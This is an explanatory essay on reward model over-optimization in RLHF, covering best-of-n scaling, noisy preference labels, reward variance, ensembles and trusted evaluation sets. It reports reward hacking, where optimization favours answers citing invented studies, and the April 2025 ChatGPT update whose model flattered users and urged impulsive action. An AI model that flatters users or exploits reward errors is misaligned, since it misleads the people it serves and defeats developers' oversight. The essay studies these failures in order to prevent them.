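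Community Notes lets the virologist write a note that explains the error and links to the evidence, which is more useful than giving her extra votes. Other people can check the evidence before they rate the note. Her influence depends on whether they find the evidence convincing, so the platform doesn't need to identify her. This works well for an error like a misquoted statistic, but badly for a flaw that takes years of training to understand. For such flaws, a platform still needs experts it has chosen itself, and it can use the crowd's votes and notes to decide what they review first.

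## What happens when an AI system is optimized against learned judgments

A video platform scores videos that people have already made, whereas training keeps changing a language model's answers as long as doing so raises their score. A reward model can therefore match the target judgment on nearly every ordinary answer and still be a poor training goal, because optimization finds high-scoring answers, including ones that the reward model overrates. *Over-optimization* means continuing to train after higher scores stop corresponding to better answers.

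### Choosing the best of n answers

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is to have a language model write n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose the answers' true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score equals true quality plus an independent error with the same average and spread. This reward model picks the better of two random answers 75% of the time. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that in this case becomes

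expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The two variances are equal, so the chosen answer is on average half as good as its score implies. Searching through more answers still helps, but less than the scores suggest.

Now suppose the annotators never looked up citations, and one answer in 1,000 cites an invented study. The reward model scores all of these answers 10, although their true quality is −2. The model's accuracy on random pairs falls by only about 0.15 percentage points, too little for an ordinary test to detect.

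| Answers to choose from | Score, independent errors only | True quality | Score, with invented studies | True quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.0 | −0.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 10.0 | −2.0 |

With 1,000 answers to choose from, 63% of the winners cite an invented study, and the winners are on average worse than an answer picked at random. This problem isn't visible in the score, which rises faster than before.

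Random mistakes by annotators mostly add independent error to the scores. The search can exploit a bias that the annotators share, such as trusting any citation. Independent errors can also do damage if a few of them are enormous. Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that these errors follow a bell curve or stay within narrow limits.

### The over-optimization curve

Measuring true quality at every stage of training would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimized a language model against each of the smaller models.

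True quality rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, the curves were

best of n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × ln d)

α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly over-optimization reduces it. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

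Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more labels also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model worked like stopping training early and didn't produce better answers at any given distance from that model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

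DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods follow the same kind of curve. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's RLHF course describes the same pattern as typical of real training runs, where the reward keeps climbing while scores on separate tests peak and then decline.

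The labels in Gao and colleagues' main experiment always agreed with the large reward model, so the decline came entirely from what the smaller models failed to learn from perfect labels. Annotators' biases would be a further source of error, and the experiment would not detect them, because the large reward model used as the measure of truth would have the same biases.

### How much more labels can help

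Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons M and the permitted divergence K from the starting model. It grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 1,000 to a million doubles ln M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. With ten times as many labels, training can add only about 2.3 more units of divergence before it is likely to exploit the reward model's errors.

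The researchers tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 57% for a straight line. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the square root in the formula is less certain than the conclusion that returns diminish quickly.

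They also replaced the perfect labels with random draws from the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them. Peak quality still followed the curve, though slightly less closely. This is encouraging for buyers of noisy labels, but the formula mostly reverses labels on pairs of similar quality, where mistakes matter least. The experiment also didn't include a bias shared by all the labels.

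### From noisy labels to a worse system

Reward models tolerate random labels fairly well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of a dataset's labels with random ones, and the resulting reward model still scored 0.757 and 0.629 on two benchmarks where guessing gives about 0.5. Performance fell least on safety and more on reasoning and difficult chat requests, which suggests that careful labels are most valuable for the latter two.

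The trained system can be more sensitive to errors. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studied training on mathematics problems, where a program rewards answers that match a reference answer. Training was measurably harmed when 20–30% of the reference answers were wrong, and the researchers found no safe level. When half were wrong, models trained with several corrective algorithms still did 3.1% to 7.3% worse than a model trained on clean data. Errors are probably more harmful in this setting than in preference data, because each problem has one reference answer and training rewards the same mistake every time, whereas a reward model can average over many similar comparisons.

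Cleaning up preference labels has so far improved reward models more than the systems trained with them. For example, reward models trained with SelectiveRM were clearly better at predicting labels than those trained the ordinary way, but Pan and colleagues found that the resulting chatbots were only modestly safer.

### More accurate reward models that trained worse systems

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than the most accurate ones did. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If three likely answers score 1, 2 and 3, training pushes the language model towards the third. If they score 1.99, 2.00 and 2.01, the ranking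 is the same but the push is a hundred times weaker.

*Reward variance* is the spread of the scores that a reward model gives to the answers a language model is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when this variance is low, no matter how accurate the reward model is. A reward model that can separate excellent answers from terrible ones can still have low variance for a language model that rarely writes either.

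To test this, they treated one reward model's scores as the truth and built a second model that ranked every answer identically but gave the answers scores that were closer together. Training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on the second model's scores improved true quality much more slowly than training on reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own answers correctly. For about the first two passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model even improved true quality more than training on the true scores.

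The result is mainly about speed, and the researchers had built the slowest reward model for the purpose. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. Accurate reward models also reached a given quality while changing the starting model less. A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n selection, where only the ranking matters. The experiments therefore show that accuracy isn't enough without showing that mistakes are useful.

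The best reward model also depends on which language model it trains. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on picking the one correct answer out of four. Scores predicted performance in best-of-n selection well. In reinforcement learning, however, even a top-scoring reward model could produce significantly worse results if it came from a different model lineage than the language model.

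Accuracy tests are an even weaker guide when people's preferences differ. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how reward models ranked on its test of individual preferences with how well they worked in use. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-n selection and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two older tests did worse, at 0.03 to 0.14. The coefficients imply that each ranking covered only six reward models, so even the higher correlations could be due to chance. A developer choosing between reward models should, if possible, run a short training trial with each and have people judge the results.

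### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-documented case from a widely used product is the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the causes, so the ratings are a likely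 but unproven contributor.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those it required before a launch measured flattery. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. That trial relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it was likely to reward the same flattery that the training had rewarded. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and launched the update.

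The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add tests for flattery, to block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics are good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to offer an optional early trial to users willing to give direct feedback.

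The few expert testers could not say exactly what was wrong, but their judgment was closer to the target than the trial users' judgment.

### Fresh judgments on the system's own answers

Since preference labels go out of date as a model changes, developers can pause the training, collect labels on the answers the model now gives, and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the training into k such rounds raises the final true score by

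β × d × ln k

If α is 1, β is 0.3 and d is 10, a single round of reinforcement learning reaches a true score of 3.1, and four rounds that split the same distance equally reach 7.3. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds are very short.

Razin and colleagues measured the effect of fresh labels on the reward model. They trained five reward models, each time replacing a different share of a public dataset's comparisons with comparisons between the language model's own answers.

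| Share of fresh comparisons | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on the public dataset's answers | Reward variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |

Replacing half of the comparisons gave nearly three quarters of the possible gain in accuracy on the model's own answers, with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere. A test on the public dataset alone would have ranked the reward model without fresh labels first, but it was the least accurate of the five on the answers that training would use. Reward models of this sort tended to give poor training signals that the language model could exploit.

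All these labels came from the reward model that served as the ground truth. Fresh labels from a biased source would be much less useful. In the example with invented studies, annotators who don't check citations would approve the exploit again, and the new reward model would learn to favor it more strongly.

Target judgments, by contrast, are especially efficient at this stage. Optimization makes the reward model's worst mistakes more common, so experts with a small budget can find them more easily in the trained system's answers than in ordinary ones. When 63% of the selected answers cite an invented study, an expert who checks five of them has a 99% chance of finding at least one that does. Before selection, when only one answer in 1,000 has the flaw, the expert would have to check about 4,600 to have the same chance.

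### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

Another defence is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. A common rule is

cautious score = average score − c × standard deviation of the scores

where c sets how strongly to penalize disagreement. Suppose three reward models give a sound answer 3.5, 4 and 4.5, and give an answer with an invented study 1, 9 and 10. The second answer has the higher average, 6.7 against 4. With c = 1, its cautious score is only 1.7, while the sound answer gets 3.5.

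The rule fails if the reward models make the same mistake. If they all learned from annotators who trust citations, they might give the second answer 9.5, 10 and 10.5, for a cautious score of 9.5. Disagreement between reward models can reveal what the labels left unsettled, but it is little help in finding errors on which the labels agree. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in the title of a 2023 paper, cited by Aouad and colleagues, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

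Ensembles also make only a small difference to accuracy. Duan and colleagues tested them with two small models. With 40,000 comparisons, an ensemble raised the models' scores on a standard reward-model test by 0.7 and 2.1 points. With 400,000, one score fell by 1.2 points and the other rose by 0.7. Developers also have to train and run several large models instead of one.

Duan and colleagues' own reward model represents uncertainty inside a single model. It did better than the ensemble on most tests, and with 40% of the labels corrupted it roughly matched an ordinary reward model trained with 10% to 20% corrupted. On pairs where the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12, even though the method never measures length.

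The benefits for trained systems are less clear. Duan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with their reward model raised the average over eight benchmarks by 12.2 points for one language model and 6.6 for another. But the averages they give for the starting models don't match the individual benchmark scores. The gains calculated from those scores are 7.5 and 0.2 points. Most of the first gain comes from two benchmarks, and the other six rose by an average of 0.6 points. For the second language model, four of the five competing methods had a higher average than theirs.

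### A trusted set kept out of training

A developer can detect when over-optimization begins by comparing successive versions of the system using target judgments not used in training. The trusted set should consist of requests rather than finished comparisons, so that experts can judge what the current system writes. Old comparisons only test whether the reward model can still rank old answers, which it can in the example with invented studies.

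This makes the check expensive to repeat. Having experts compare an earlier version with a later one on 400 requests costs about $87,000 at the illustrative $217 per comparison, and the result has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. An AI judge would be far cheaper, but it may share the biases that the training has exploited.

Duan and colleagues trained a system by reinforcement learning with their reward model, then had two experts compare it with the original on 50 requests, without knowing which was which. The experts preferred the trained system in 51% of their judgments and the original in 31%, and called the rest ties. One expert chose the original 42% of the time and the other 20%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The check is small, but it provides useful evidence because it doesn't depend on a reward model or an AI judge.

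A trusted set gradually becomes less reliable with repeated use, because picking the best of many versions inflates the winner's score, as happened when companies privately tested models on Arena. Picking this way also favours versions that match any mistakes the experts share. Keeping a second set for a single final test avoids the inflated score, but not the shared mistakes.

*CleanRM* (2026) calls it an open challenge to learn an accurate reward model from noisy feedback and only a few clean labels, partly because the error rate differs from one comparison to the next. Expert judgments are the best labels available, but once the reward model has learned from them, good performance on them no longer shows that it will do well on anything else. A developer who can afford only a few hundred should probably reserve some for testing before deciding how to use the rest.
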